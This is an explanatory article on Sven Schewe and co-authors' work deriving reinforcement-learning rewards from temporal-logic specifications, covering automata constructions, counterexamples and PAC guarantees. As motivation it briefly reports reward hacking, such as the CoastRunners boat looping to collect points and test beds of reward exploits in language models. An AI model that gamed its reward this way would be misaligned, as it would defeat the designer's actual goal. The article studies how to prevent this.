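# Sven Schewe's omega-regular reinforcement learning as a route to formally specified safety

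## Why specify a learning agent's goal in logic

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. Each action earns a numerical reward, and training steers the agent towards behaviour that maximises the total. A programmer has to write the function that computes these rewards. Since 2018 Sven Schewe, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, has worked with Ernst Moritz Hahn, Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak on an alternative in which the designer states the goal as a formula about infinite sequences of events and an algorithm derives the rewards from it. Their joint papers list the six names alphabetically, so they are cited under Hahn's name.

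Logical specifications address the problem of reward misspecification, in which maximising the reward function produces behaviour that the designer did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also earned a reward for each green block it hit along the track. Designers often add such intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Here they changed which behaviour was optimal, and the boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

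This failure also occurs outside racing games. In *Reward hacking*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2025) collected four environments with misspecified rewards, including traffic control and blood glucose monitoring. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, built to study how the same failure emerges in language models.

Writing a reward by hand combines the tasks of stating precisely what the designer wants and turning that statement into numbers. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues identify the faithful translation of the designer's intent into a scalar reward as a significant obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning. They argue that logic helps with both tasks, because a formula captures the objective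 precisely and an algorithm can then turn it into a reward. They call a reward faithful if maximising it also maximises the probability of meeting the specification.

Three years later, the group tied the argument to safety more openly in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023). They regard the use of reinforcement learning in safety-critical design as inevitable, and they find logical requirements easier to express and interpret than scalar rewards. They object that engineers currently translate "often instinctive" objectives into rewards by hand, so the result depends on the engineer's skill and there is no formal specification to check the reward against.

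The formula "F finish", meaning that the boat eventually crosses the line, would have ruled out circling for ever, but it would not have required speed, because "eventually" sets no deadline. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) discusses this game and suggests giving the usual rewards only if the boat eventually finishes. But if scoring stops at the finish line, a boat that circles for an hour and then finishes still meets the condition and outscores a boat that finishes at once. Hahn, Perez and colleagues think it impossible to eliminate such gaming beforehand, though catching it can reveal a constraint that the designer forgot to write down.

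That is a more modest claim than some in the field make. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), lists rewards with formal semantics as a way to avoid reward misspecification, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation (an agent learning the wrong goal from its training). The boat example supports only the more modest claim. A correct translation prevents mismatches between the formula and the reward, but it doesn't fix an error in the formula itself, although that error is now in one line of text that a colleague can read.

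Schewe's background is in engineering safety-critical systems, not in AI takeover or AI governance. According to his own page, *Sven Schewe*, he worked after his first degree as a systems engineer in the German Navy's Command and Control Systems Command, where he specified and built such systems. He took a doctorate at Saarland University in 2008 and moved to Liverpool, where he has taught a master's course on safety and dependability ever since. He studies automata over infinite words and games of infinite duration, which computer scientists use to prove that a system satisfies a logical property or to construct one that does. From October 2024 to September 2026 he hosted Trivedi on a Royal Society Wolfson fellowship for work on reinforcement learning for implantable medical devices. The University of Liverpool's *Sven Schewe* page gives his post as Head of Trustworthy Computing and lists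 grants that include defence-laboratory funding for AI test metrics and for the safety of an autonomous underwater vehicle.

### One formula, from environment to automaton

The group's founding paper, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offers a typical requirement: the agent should eventually stay within a given set of states, and should at all times avoid another set. In symbols this is

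(F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap).

F stands for "finally" (at some point) and G for "globally" (at every point from now on). For example, a robot might have to find its charging bay and stay there without ever falling down the stairwell. F G goal means that the robot at some point settles in the bay for good. Reversing the operators to G F goal would only require it to keep coming back, however many times it leaves.

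The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. A labelling function specifies which of the formula's basic propositions, here "goal" and "trap", hold at each state or transition. A policy, which the papers often call a strategy, is a rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, chance determines which infinite run occurs. Each run yields an infinite sequence of labels that either satisfies the formula or does not, and the policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. If the robot always reaches its bay safely through one corridor but falls down the stairwell one time in ten when it takes another, the policies that use these corridors have satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0.9, even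 if the second corridor is much shorter.

This approach depends on accurate labels. If a faulty sensor reports "goal" when the robot is outside the bay, a policy can satisfy the formula even though the robot never reaches the bay.

The formula is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences over time. LTL builds formulas from basic propositions using "not", "or" and two temporal operators: X φ (φ holds at the next step) and φ U ψ (φ holds until ψ does, and ψ eventually holds). F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates "not F not φ". Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular objective, which is a set of acceptable infinite behaviours that a finite automaton can recognise. LTL cannot express some omega-regular objectives, such as the requirement that a light be on at every second step, whatever happens in between.

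The automaton turns the formula into something that a program can track step by step. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, reads one set of labels at a time, and accepts an infinite sequence if some run on it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For the running formula two states are enough:

- In the state "waiting", the automaton can stay where it is as long as trap is false. Whenever goal is true and trap is false, it can instead move to "committed".
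- In the state "committed", the only transition is a loop, open when goal is true and trap is false. This loop is the accepting transition.

A run fails if no transition matches the current labels. An accepting run must therefore commit at some moment and loop from then on, which is possible exactly when the formula holds.

This automaton is nondeterministic because it can either wait or commit when the robot enters the bay. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G goal. A deterministic automaton has only one move for each state and input, so it would have to distinguish the robot's final arrival from earlier visits using only the inputs read so far.

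In the group's method, the agent therefore makes the choice. The group forms the product MDP, in which the environment and the automaton run together. A state of the product is a pair, such as (corridor, waiting), and at each step the agent picks an action for the robot and a move for the automaton. If the agent commits too early and the robot slips out of the bay, the automaton's run fails, even though the robot might have returned and stayed. The satisfaction probability in the product can therefore be lower than the true one. With a good-for-MDPs automaton, the highest achievable satisfaction probability in the product equals the highest true one for every finite MDP. The two-state automaton has this property because the agent loses nothing by waiting to commit until the robot is in a region where it can keep goal true and trap false forever.

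Graph algorithms can compute an optimal policy on the product if the transition probabilities are known, but in reinforcement learning they are unknown. The group focuses on model-free learning, in which the agent learns a policy from experience without estimating those probabilities, and such algorithms need a reward.

### Why the behaviour has to be infinite

Many of the systems in Schewe's field run without end. His examples include air traffic control, communication controllers in cars, and security protocols, and a pacemaker would also fit. A requirement on such a system covers its entire infinite run, which makes it hard to apply a method that learns from outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Guarantees That Hold for Ever* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022), an invited talk at FMICS 2022, addresses this problem, since nobody can wait an infinite amount of time to assess success and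 then update. FMICS, a conference on formal methods for industrial critical systems, had announced a keynote by Schewe on trustworthy AI for its 2022 meeting.

In the running formula, one step into the stairwell permanently violates G ¬trap. But no finite history can show whether F G goal holds, because even after a year, a robot that has stayed in its bay can still leave, and one that has wandered can still return for good.

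In their 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues explain why an agent should not be rewarded simply for how often the automaton takes an accepting transition. Suppose one policy is certain to satisfy the specification and takes an accepting transition every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking one. At one unit of reward per accepting transition, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5. An agent that maximises average reward will choose the second, although it is half as likely to satisfy the specification. The reward therefore has to be designed differently, which the group's constructions attempt to do.

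### Reward machines

Related research from Sheila McIlraith's group in Toronto also uses an automaton to define the agent's rewards. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define a reward machine as a finite-state machine that takes event labels as input and outputs rewards. In one of their examples, a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine moves from its initial state to a second state when the robot picks up coffee, then outputs a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The reward for entering the office therefore depends on earlier events, which an ordinary reward function of the current state and action cannot capture.

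Their main motive was to speed up learning. Most methods treat the reward function as a black box, although the programmer who wrote it could give the agent access to it. With access to the machine, an agent can take account of the task's two stages and use one experience to update what it has learned about both.

Reward machines can be generated automatically from logical formulas. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) let designers write pairs (r : φ), where the agent receives r whenever its history so far satisfies φ, and compile the pairs into a reward machine. The compilation goes through automata on finite words and, for the temporal logics they use, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though they report that existing tools work well in practice. From standard LTL they pick out the safe formulas, which a finite history can refute, and the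 co-safe ones, which a finite history can establish. G ¬trap is safe and F finish is co-safe. F G goal is neither, so there is no moment at which a machine could reward its fulfilment.

In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues say that reward machines interpret specifications over finite histories and let the designer attach arbitrary scalar rewards to events, whereas the rewards in their own method follow strictly from the specification. Reward machines can run forever, since Toro Icarte and colleagues allow machines without terminal states, but each reward depends only on the finite past, and the designer still chooses its size.

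*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* gives an example of what can go wrong. A robot patrols the four corner rooms A, B, C and D of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. A dangling wire blocks the path from A to B. The robot can reach B through D and C and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, which disables it permanently with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the direct path. If the four sides are equally long, a safe round takes six sides and a short one four. The safe patrol then earns an average of 1/6, or about 0.17, per side, and the risky one earns 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.2. A robot that maximises its average reward will therefore attempt the repair. A penalty for damage could make the safe patrol the better choice, but the right penalty depends on the route lengths and the chance of damage, which the designer may not know.

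The example is evidence against giving a fixed reward per round more than against reward machines as such. In a lecture announced as Peking University's *Reinforcement Learning and AI Safety* (2025), Luke Ong of NTU Singapore presented a proof that every omega-regular problem can be reduced to maximising long-run average reward, using a finite-memory reward machine and preserving optimality. A reward machine can express the right objective if someone derives its rewards correctly.

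Schewe and his co-authors also consider logic insufficient on its own. If a robot must deliver both mail and coffee, and should preferably fetch the mail first so that the coffee stays hot, an omega-regular objective can require both deliveries but has no natural way to express the preference. Their omega-regular reward machines therefore combine omega-regular objectives with rewards. The agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, and only then the discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. When the patrol was specified this way, the robot learned to take the long way round the wire.

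## What has been proved about turning a specification into a reward

The first attempt to derive such a reward included a theorem that turned out to be false. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) translated the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. The agent has no automaton moves to choose because the automaton is deterministic, but the acceptance condition is more complicated than a Büchi automaton's. It is a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

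Sadigh and colleagues defined a separate reward function for each pair, with a positive reward in good states, a penalty in bad ones and zero elsewhere. The agent learns one policy per pair by maximising the discounted sum of rewards, and the designer checks whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1. According to the researchers' theorem, at least one of the learned policies will, if such a policy exists, the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

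Hahn and colleagues refuted this in 2018 with a grid of four cells. The formula (F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b requires a robot to eventually stay forever in one of two goal cells and never to enter the forbidden cell b. In each cell the robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. Both neighbours of the starting cell are goal cells, so the robot is certain to succeed if it goes once and then rests forever.

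But each Rabin pair covers only one goal cell. Suppose p = 1/2 and the agent is trained on the rewards for g₀. If it lands in g₀, it rests. If it lands in g₁, resting earns it nothing, so it goes again, returning to the start half the time and entering the forbidden cell otherwise. Its success probability v satisfies v = 1/2 + v/4, so v = 2/3. The rewards for g₁ also lead to 2/3. The right pair depends on where the agent happens to land, so nobody can pick it in advance.

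Their second counterexample needs only one pair, with an empty bad set, so there is no penalty to adjust. One action guarantees the formula, while another risks violating it for a probability p of reaching a cell with more frequent accepting transitions. If p exceeds 1/2, an agent that maximises average reward takes the risk, as does one that maximises discounted reward with a discount factor near 1. This is the same flaw as in the earlier example of the policy that accepts only every ten steps.

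Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that a different reward on the same Rabin automaton would not have helped in general. The result covers rewards that depend only on the automaton's current transition and on adjustable parameters, even if those parameters are tuned to the environment. The proof relies on the fact that, under discounted, average and other common reward objectives, a policy that chooses at random between the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal.

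Consider the requirement that from some point on only the letter a appears, or only the letter b. A two-state Rabin automaton can check this by remembering the last letter. If the agent chooses the letters, "always a" and "always b" both satisfy the requirement, so a faithful reward must make both optimal. That reward also makes it optimal to choose each letter by tossing a coin, although doing so violates the requirement with probability 1.

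The result doesn't rule out translations that use extra memory. Parity automata, another deterministic type, have a faithful translation, but Hahn and colleagues note that converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can make it factorially larger.

### Automata that need no foresight

The group turned instead to Büchi automata, which have no bad sets. The 2018 paper uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have an initial part without accepting transitions and a final part in which each input allows at most one move. The only nondeterminism is in when and where to cross from the initial part to the final part, which the agent has to guess. The automaton with the states "waiting" and "committed" is limit-deterministic.

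Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, named the good-for-MDPs property and gave an example of an automaton that lacks it. This automaton accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, but at each step it must guess the next letter before reading it. Someone who knew the whole sequence could always guess correctly, so the true satisfaction probability is 1. If a fair coin produces the letters, the probability of n correct guesses in a row is 1/2ⁿ, and the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0. An agent learning on the product of this automaton and the coin-flip process would therefore learn a satisfaction probability of 0 for a requirement that every sequence meets.

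The loss can also be partial. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an example in which the automaton has to commit too early to one of two acceptable continuations. The best guess is right with probability 2/3, so the product gives a value of 2/3 when the true value is 1. A learning curve would not reveal that the automaton was at fault.

Limited nondeterminism is harmless in a finite MDP because, with probability 1, a run eventually settles in a region where the same states and choices keep recurring. Schewe and colleagues point out that the agent then has unlimited chances to resolve the automaton's choices correctly. An adversary in a two-player game could exploit a single mistake, so automata for games must meet a stricter condition.

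Designers can use constructions that guarantee an automaton is good for MDPs, so they don't have to test for the property. Schewe and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for testing an arbitrary automaton, and they prove the problem PSPACE-hard, which makes a fast general test very unlikely. They also show that some nondeterministic automata with about n states have no equivalent good-for-MDPs automaton with fewer than 2ⁿ states.

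The number of choices an automaton offers affects learning, as does its number of states. When the agent crosses into the final part of a limit-deterministic automaton, it may have to choose among exponentially many subsets of states, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. Hahn and colleagues therefore constructed "slim" automata, which are also good for MDPs but have at most two successors for any state and input.

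### The reduction to reaching a sink

Since no agent can observe infinitely many accepting transitions, Hahn and colleagues replaced that goal in 2018 with an event that happens at a definite moment. Their construction uses a parameter ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1:

1. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton.
2. Add a new state, the sink, which the agent can never leave.
3. Redirect each accepting transition to the sink with probability 1 − ζ. With probability ζ the transition proceeds as before.
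4. Give a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and no other reward.

A run that would take n accepting transitions escapes the sink with probability ζⁿ, so a run that would take infinitely many reaches the sink with probability 1. The error comes from runs that would take some accepting transitions and then no more, because they may reach the sink before they fail.

The theorem states that for every finite MDP there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof bounds the error. It is enough to consider policies that choose one fixed action in each product state. For such a policy, let a be the true satisfaction probability and p the probability of reaching the sink. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a set of states that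 it never leaves. Then

a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) f.

The left inequality holds because satisfying runs always reach the sink. The right one holds because a run that violates the specification can reach the sink only through the accepting transitions it takes before it settles, each of which leads there with probability 1 − ζ. Because there are finitely many such policies, f has a largest value f_max, and there is a gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If (1 − ζ) f_max < δ, violating runs add too little to a worse policy's probability of reaching the sink for it to exceed that of the best policy.

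Suppose a robot can try to satisfy the formula about the charging bay by following one of two policies. Policy A takes it to a faulty bay, where it commits, takes 20 accepting transitions and is then pushed out, so it always fails. Policy B takes it past the stairwell, where it falls with probability 0.5. Otherwise it reaches a sound bay and stays there for ever. The true satisfaction probabilities are 0 for policy A and 0.5 for policy B.

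In the modified product, B scores 0.5 for every ζ and A scores 1 − ζ²⁰. At ζ = 0.9, A scores 0.878, so the agent chooses A, the policy that never works. At ζ = 0.99, A scores 0.182, so the agent chooses B. The ranking is right only if ζ is above about 0.966. The condition in the proof is slightly stricter. With f_max = 20 and δ = 0.5, it requires ζ above 0.975. If the faulty bay held the robot for 2,000 steps instead of 20, the ranking would be right only if ζ were above about 0.9997.

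The threshold therefore depends on an environment the agent has yet to learn about. The theorem guarantees that a suitable ζ exists but does not give its value. Choosing a value extremely close to 1 is safe in principle, but a successful run then needs an average of 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions before it receives its reward. That average is 100 transitions at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999.

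If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for every ζ the policy with the best score does too, because only a policy that never fails can reach the sink with probability 1. Worse policies may still be ranked in the wrong order. The difference in score between a correct policy and an incorrect one can also be too small to measure. If B were certain to succeed, the scores at ζ = 0.5 would be 1 for B and about 0.999999 for A. Hahn and colleagues observed this problem on a small model built for the purpose, where at low ζ their learning algorithm treated a policy that always fails and one that always succeeds as equally good.

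### Earlier rewards and the choice of discount

In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues kept the sink but gave a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it led to the sink. Since each accepting transition reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ, the expected total reward is the old score divided by 1 − ζ. In the example with ζ = 0.99, the expected total is 18.2 for A and 50 for B. The ranking and the threshold are unchanged, but the agent gets its first reward much earlier. However, the total varies widely between attempts because it depends on when the agent happens to enter the sink.

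They removed this source of variation by replacing the sink with a discount applied only at accepting transitions. The first accepting transition earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ², and so on, however many steps lie between them. This also removes the earlier preference for frequent success. The policy that is certain to accept every ten steps now earns 1/(1 − ζ), and the one that has a 0.5 chance of accepting at every step, and otherwise never accepts, earns half of that. The practical drawback is that the learning software has to support a discount that applies only on some transitions.

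Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar scheme with two discount factors. In an accepting state the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and later rewards shrink by the factor γ_B. In every other state it earns nothing, and later rewards shrink by γ. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ goes to 1, provided that

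(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0.

Both discount factors may approach 1, but γ must approach it faster, so that waiting is discounted much less than accepting. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the certain but slow policy scores about 0.92 and the fast gamble 0.5. With both factors at 0.99, the slow policy scores only about 0.1, so the agent chooses the gamble.

Bozkurt and colleagues included a discount outside the accepting states because Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, can get stuck without one. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and updates that estimate using the estimates for the next state. If every estimate starts at 1 and the agent moves around a loop with no reward and no discount, each update gives 1 again, so the estimates never fall. Hahn and colleagues agree that this second discount is needed but prefer to treat it as part of the learning algorithm. Combined with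 Q-learning's ordinary discount γ, their scheme becomes equivalent to Bozkurt's, with γ_B = ζγ. In their version, ζ makes the reward faithful and γ makes the estimates converge, so each property can be proved separately.

Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate, Daniel Kroening and colleagues also derive rewards from limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Hahn and colleagues say this method uses a constant discount factor, which they call "not technically correct" but usually effective in practice. The 0.99 example shows how a constant discount can fail when every accepting transition earns the same reward. But the error changes the agent's choice only if a less reliable policy takes accepting transitions sooner or more often than a more reliable one, which may be why the method usually works.

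Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, object that translations to discounted reward, including Bozkurt's and Hasanbeig's, generally preserve optimality only for a suitable discount factor, which nobody can choose without knowing the transition probabilities. The same objection applies to ζ. Bozkurt's and Hahn's theorems establish that good settings exist for each environment, but earlier work that Le and colleagues cite rules out a single discounted translation that works for all environments.

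### Translations to average reward

Le and colleagues therefore translated to long-run average reward, and Luke Ong presented their proof in the Peking University lecture. They first showed that the reward must have memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and at each step it can either wait at home or drive to the station and back. No reward that depends only on the current move can distinguish a car that makes one trip and then waits forever from a car that never leaves, because a single trip does not change an average over infinitely many steps.

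Their solution is a reward machine that tracks the state of a deterministic Rabin automaton and records every transition of the product seen so far. The machine uses this record to identify sets of product states in which the agent could stay forever and satisfy the formula by taking one prescribed action in each state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in such a set. If it deviates from the prescribed action, the rewards stop and can resume only after the agent discovers a new transition.

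With probability 1, a run that settles in one of these sets averages 1 per step and any other run averages 0. The frequency of accepting transitions no longer matters, because the agent is rewarded for every step. The impossibility result for Rabin automata does not apply to this machine, which uses the extra memory that the result excludes. The machine has no parameter that depends on the environment. It is also robust to small errors, since a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

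The machine is exponentially large because it records transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, a machine the size of the automaton is enough. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that observes the state completely. A machine that received only the labels as input could not do the same job.

An algorithm still has to maximise the average reward. Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems with increasing precision, using discount factors 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, … They prove that, with probability 1, every policy from some point in the sequence onwards is optimal. Nobody can tell when that point has been reached, so the result guarantees learning in the limit but doesn't bound how long it takes.

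*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, by Milad Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi, Trivedi and others (2025; journal version March 2026), gives a more practical construction. Schewe was not a co-author. The construction is meant for an agent that learns during one uninterrupted run, without anyone returning it to a starting state. Its reward machine has the same states as the Büchi automaton. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and lets the agent reset the automaton, but not the environment, at a penalty. Without the reset, an early commitment could trap the agent in one part of the automaton, and the standard algorithms for average reward require that the agent can get back to every state.

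Rewarding each accepting transition failed in the earlier examples, and it works here only because Kazemi and colleagues restrict the problem. The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The specification must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that adding any finite history in front of an acceptable behaviour leaves it acceptable. Under these two conditions the best achievable satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, so a policy that succeeds often but carries a lasting risk of failure cannot earn more reward than one that succeeds more slowly but with certainty.

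F G goal meets the condition on specifications, but G ¬trap does not, because a single past fall violates it permanently. The method therefore excludes the "never" half of the running formula. A designer could require the whole formula to hold only from some point on, but that would allow any finite number of falls first. The condition on the environment is equally restrictive, because a robot wrecked at the bottom of a stairwell cannot get back to where it was. Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to environments with some states that the agent eventually leaves for good, but only for fairness specifications such as G F goal, whose truth does not change when a finite history is added or removed.

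The reset penalty also brings back a threshold that depends on the environment, because the penalty must be large enough that no policy gains by resetting forever. The proof requires a penalty above 1/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets among policies that keep resetting. If every such policy resets at least once every 50 steps on average, a penalty above 50 is enough, but the designer would need to know the environment to be sure of that number.

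## What can be guaranteed in an unknown environment

The theorems on faithful rewards say which policy a perfect learner would end up with. A designer also needs to know how close a real learner comes, and what it does on the way there. There are three separate promises to ask for:

- **A limit guarantee.** With probability 1, the satisfaction probability of the learned policy approaches the best achievable value as training continues, but with no deadline.
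- **A PAC guarantee** (short for "probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. After a number of samples bounded in advance, the policy is within ε of the best satisfaction probability, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Safety during learning.** The agent keeps to the safety requirement while it is still exploring.

In the omega-regular programme, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge in the limit to a policy that maximises the reward. This policy also maximises the satisfaction probability if ζ is above its threshold, but Chang and Bansal (2026) point out in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that nobody can certify a value of ζ in advance.

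The reward translations give neither a PAC guarantee nor safety during learning. The formula G ¬trap describes the policy that training should produce but doesn't restrict what the robot does during training, so a robot learning from this reward has to fall down the stairwell to learn to avoid it.

### The requirement never to fail

In 2021 two groups independently proved that no algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee for LTL in general, so the missing guarantee is not a defect of these particular rewards. Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved this for safety specifications in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using pairs of environments that look alike to the learner but require opposite policies.

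Suppose a pump must never fail and can run at setting A or setting B. One setting never causes a failure and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one at each step, but the agent does not know which is which. The satisfaction probability is 1 if the agent always uses the sound setting. It drops to 0 if the agent always uses the faulty one, because even a tiny constant chance of failure at each step makes an eventual failure certain.

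Yet an agent that spends 100,000 steps at the faulty setting will see no failure with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, which is about 0.905. After 100,000 steps, the agent has therefore usually seen nothing that distinguishes the settings, and it has to guess. Whatever rule it uses to guess, it will be right at most about 55% of the time in at least one of the two cases, A being sound or B being sound. A longer trial does not solve the problem, because for any number of steps fixed in advance, some failure chance is so small that the agent will probably see no failure.

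Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness: a tiny error in a transition probability can change the value of a policy from 1 to 0. Discounted reward is robust to such errors. If the pump earns 1 per step until it fails and the discount factor is 0.99, the total is 100 in the sound setting and 99.99 in the faulty one. Because these totals are so close, an agent can get nearly the best reward without knowing which setting is sound, but its reward is also almost no evidence of whether it satisfies the formula. The sink construction has the same problem, with values of 1 and about 0.9999 for the two settings at ζ = 0.99.

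Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, found that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. For example, "the light is on now and at the next step" is finitary, but G ¬trap, F finish and F G goal are not.

In their proof an agent waits in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In a twin environment the actions have swapped roles. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least

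log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples, even if a simulator lets it start from any state it likes. With δ = 0.1, that is 1.6 million samples for a p of one in a million and 1.6 billion for a p of one in a billion. Yang and colleagues also ran the algorithms of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a reliable result rose steeply as p fell.

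How much this matters depends on how long the system has to run. "No failure in the next 10,000 steps" is finitary, so PAC algorithms exist for it. The two pump settings satisfy it with probabilities 1 and 0.99, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. That guarantee may be enough for a device with a short service life. Over ten million steps, however, the faulty setting is almost certain to fail, and a test long enough to expose it may be impractical.

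### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), three of Schewe's regular co-authors, show in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that giving the learner one extra number, the environment's ε-recurrence time, is enough for a guarantee. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually settles for good in a closed set of states and keeps returning to each of them. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed set twice. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest such T among the policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

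T is the number of steps a run needs before its finite behaviour reveals its infinite behaviour. At the pump's faulty setting, the closed set is the failed state. With ε = 0.05, T is about three million steps.

The algorithm is model-based, so it estimates the transition probabilities:

1. Count how often the agent has tried each action in each state of the product MDP. After k tries, treat the pair of state and action as known.
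2. Build a model that uses the observed frequencies for known pairs and assumes that every unknown pair leads straight to success.
3. Compute the best policy in this model, run it for T steps from the start, and update the counts.
4. Stop when the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

The optimistic assumption in step 2 leads the agent to explore what it has not yet tried. Perez and colleagues proved that the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. They also bounded the number of steps the agent takes with a policy more than 9ε from the best. This bound is polynomial in the size of the product, 1/ε and 1/δ, and grows with the cube of T.

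One of their tests shows how much experience this takes. A robot on a small grid has to keep returning to two cells while avoiding a trap. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires k to be about 71 million tries for each of the 48 state-action pairs, and the run took about 40 minutes. This guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the best, with 90% probability. Every policy they observed was optimal, which suggests to them that k is larger than necessary.

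The designer also has to get T from somewhere. If p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability and |S| the number of states, then under any fixed policy

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

On the grid, where p_min is 0.2, this bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. Knowing p_min therefore restores the guarantee in theory, but finding a usable T requires much more specific knowledge of the environment.

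*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) also assumes a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and it lets the agent return to its starting state. With that bound, the algorithm can treat a transition as probably impossible if it has not occurred after enough tries. It then identifies the regions where the agent can satisfy the formula and learns to reach them. Regret is the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the current policy, added up over K training episodes. It grows roughly as √K, so the average gap per episode shrinks towards 0. In a grid experiment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than that of Perez and colleagues.

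A small average gap still allows bad episodes. A learner that used a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one otherwise, would have regret of at most √K over K episodes. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* and prove a stronger result for reachability, the task of maximising the probability of reaching a target state. Their algorithm does not need to know p_min. At stage k it assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. If the true value is one in a million, the assumption holds from stage 20 onwards, and so does the PAC guarantee for each stage. Once ε is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any ε-optimal policy is optimal. The error probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some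 stage on every policy the algorithm learns is optimal.

A user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached that stage, so the guarantee still holds only in the limit. Palasamudram and colleagues extend it to other specifications by first finding the states from which the agent can succeed with certainty. Which states these are depends on which transitions are possible, and for the pump that is what has to be determined.

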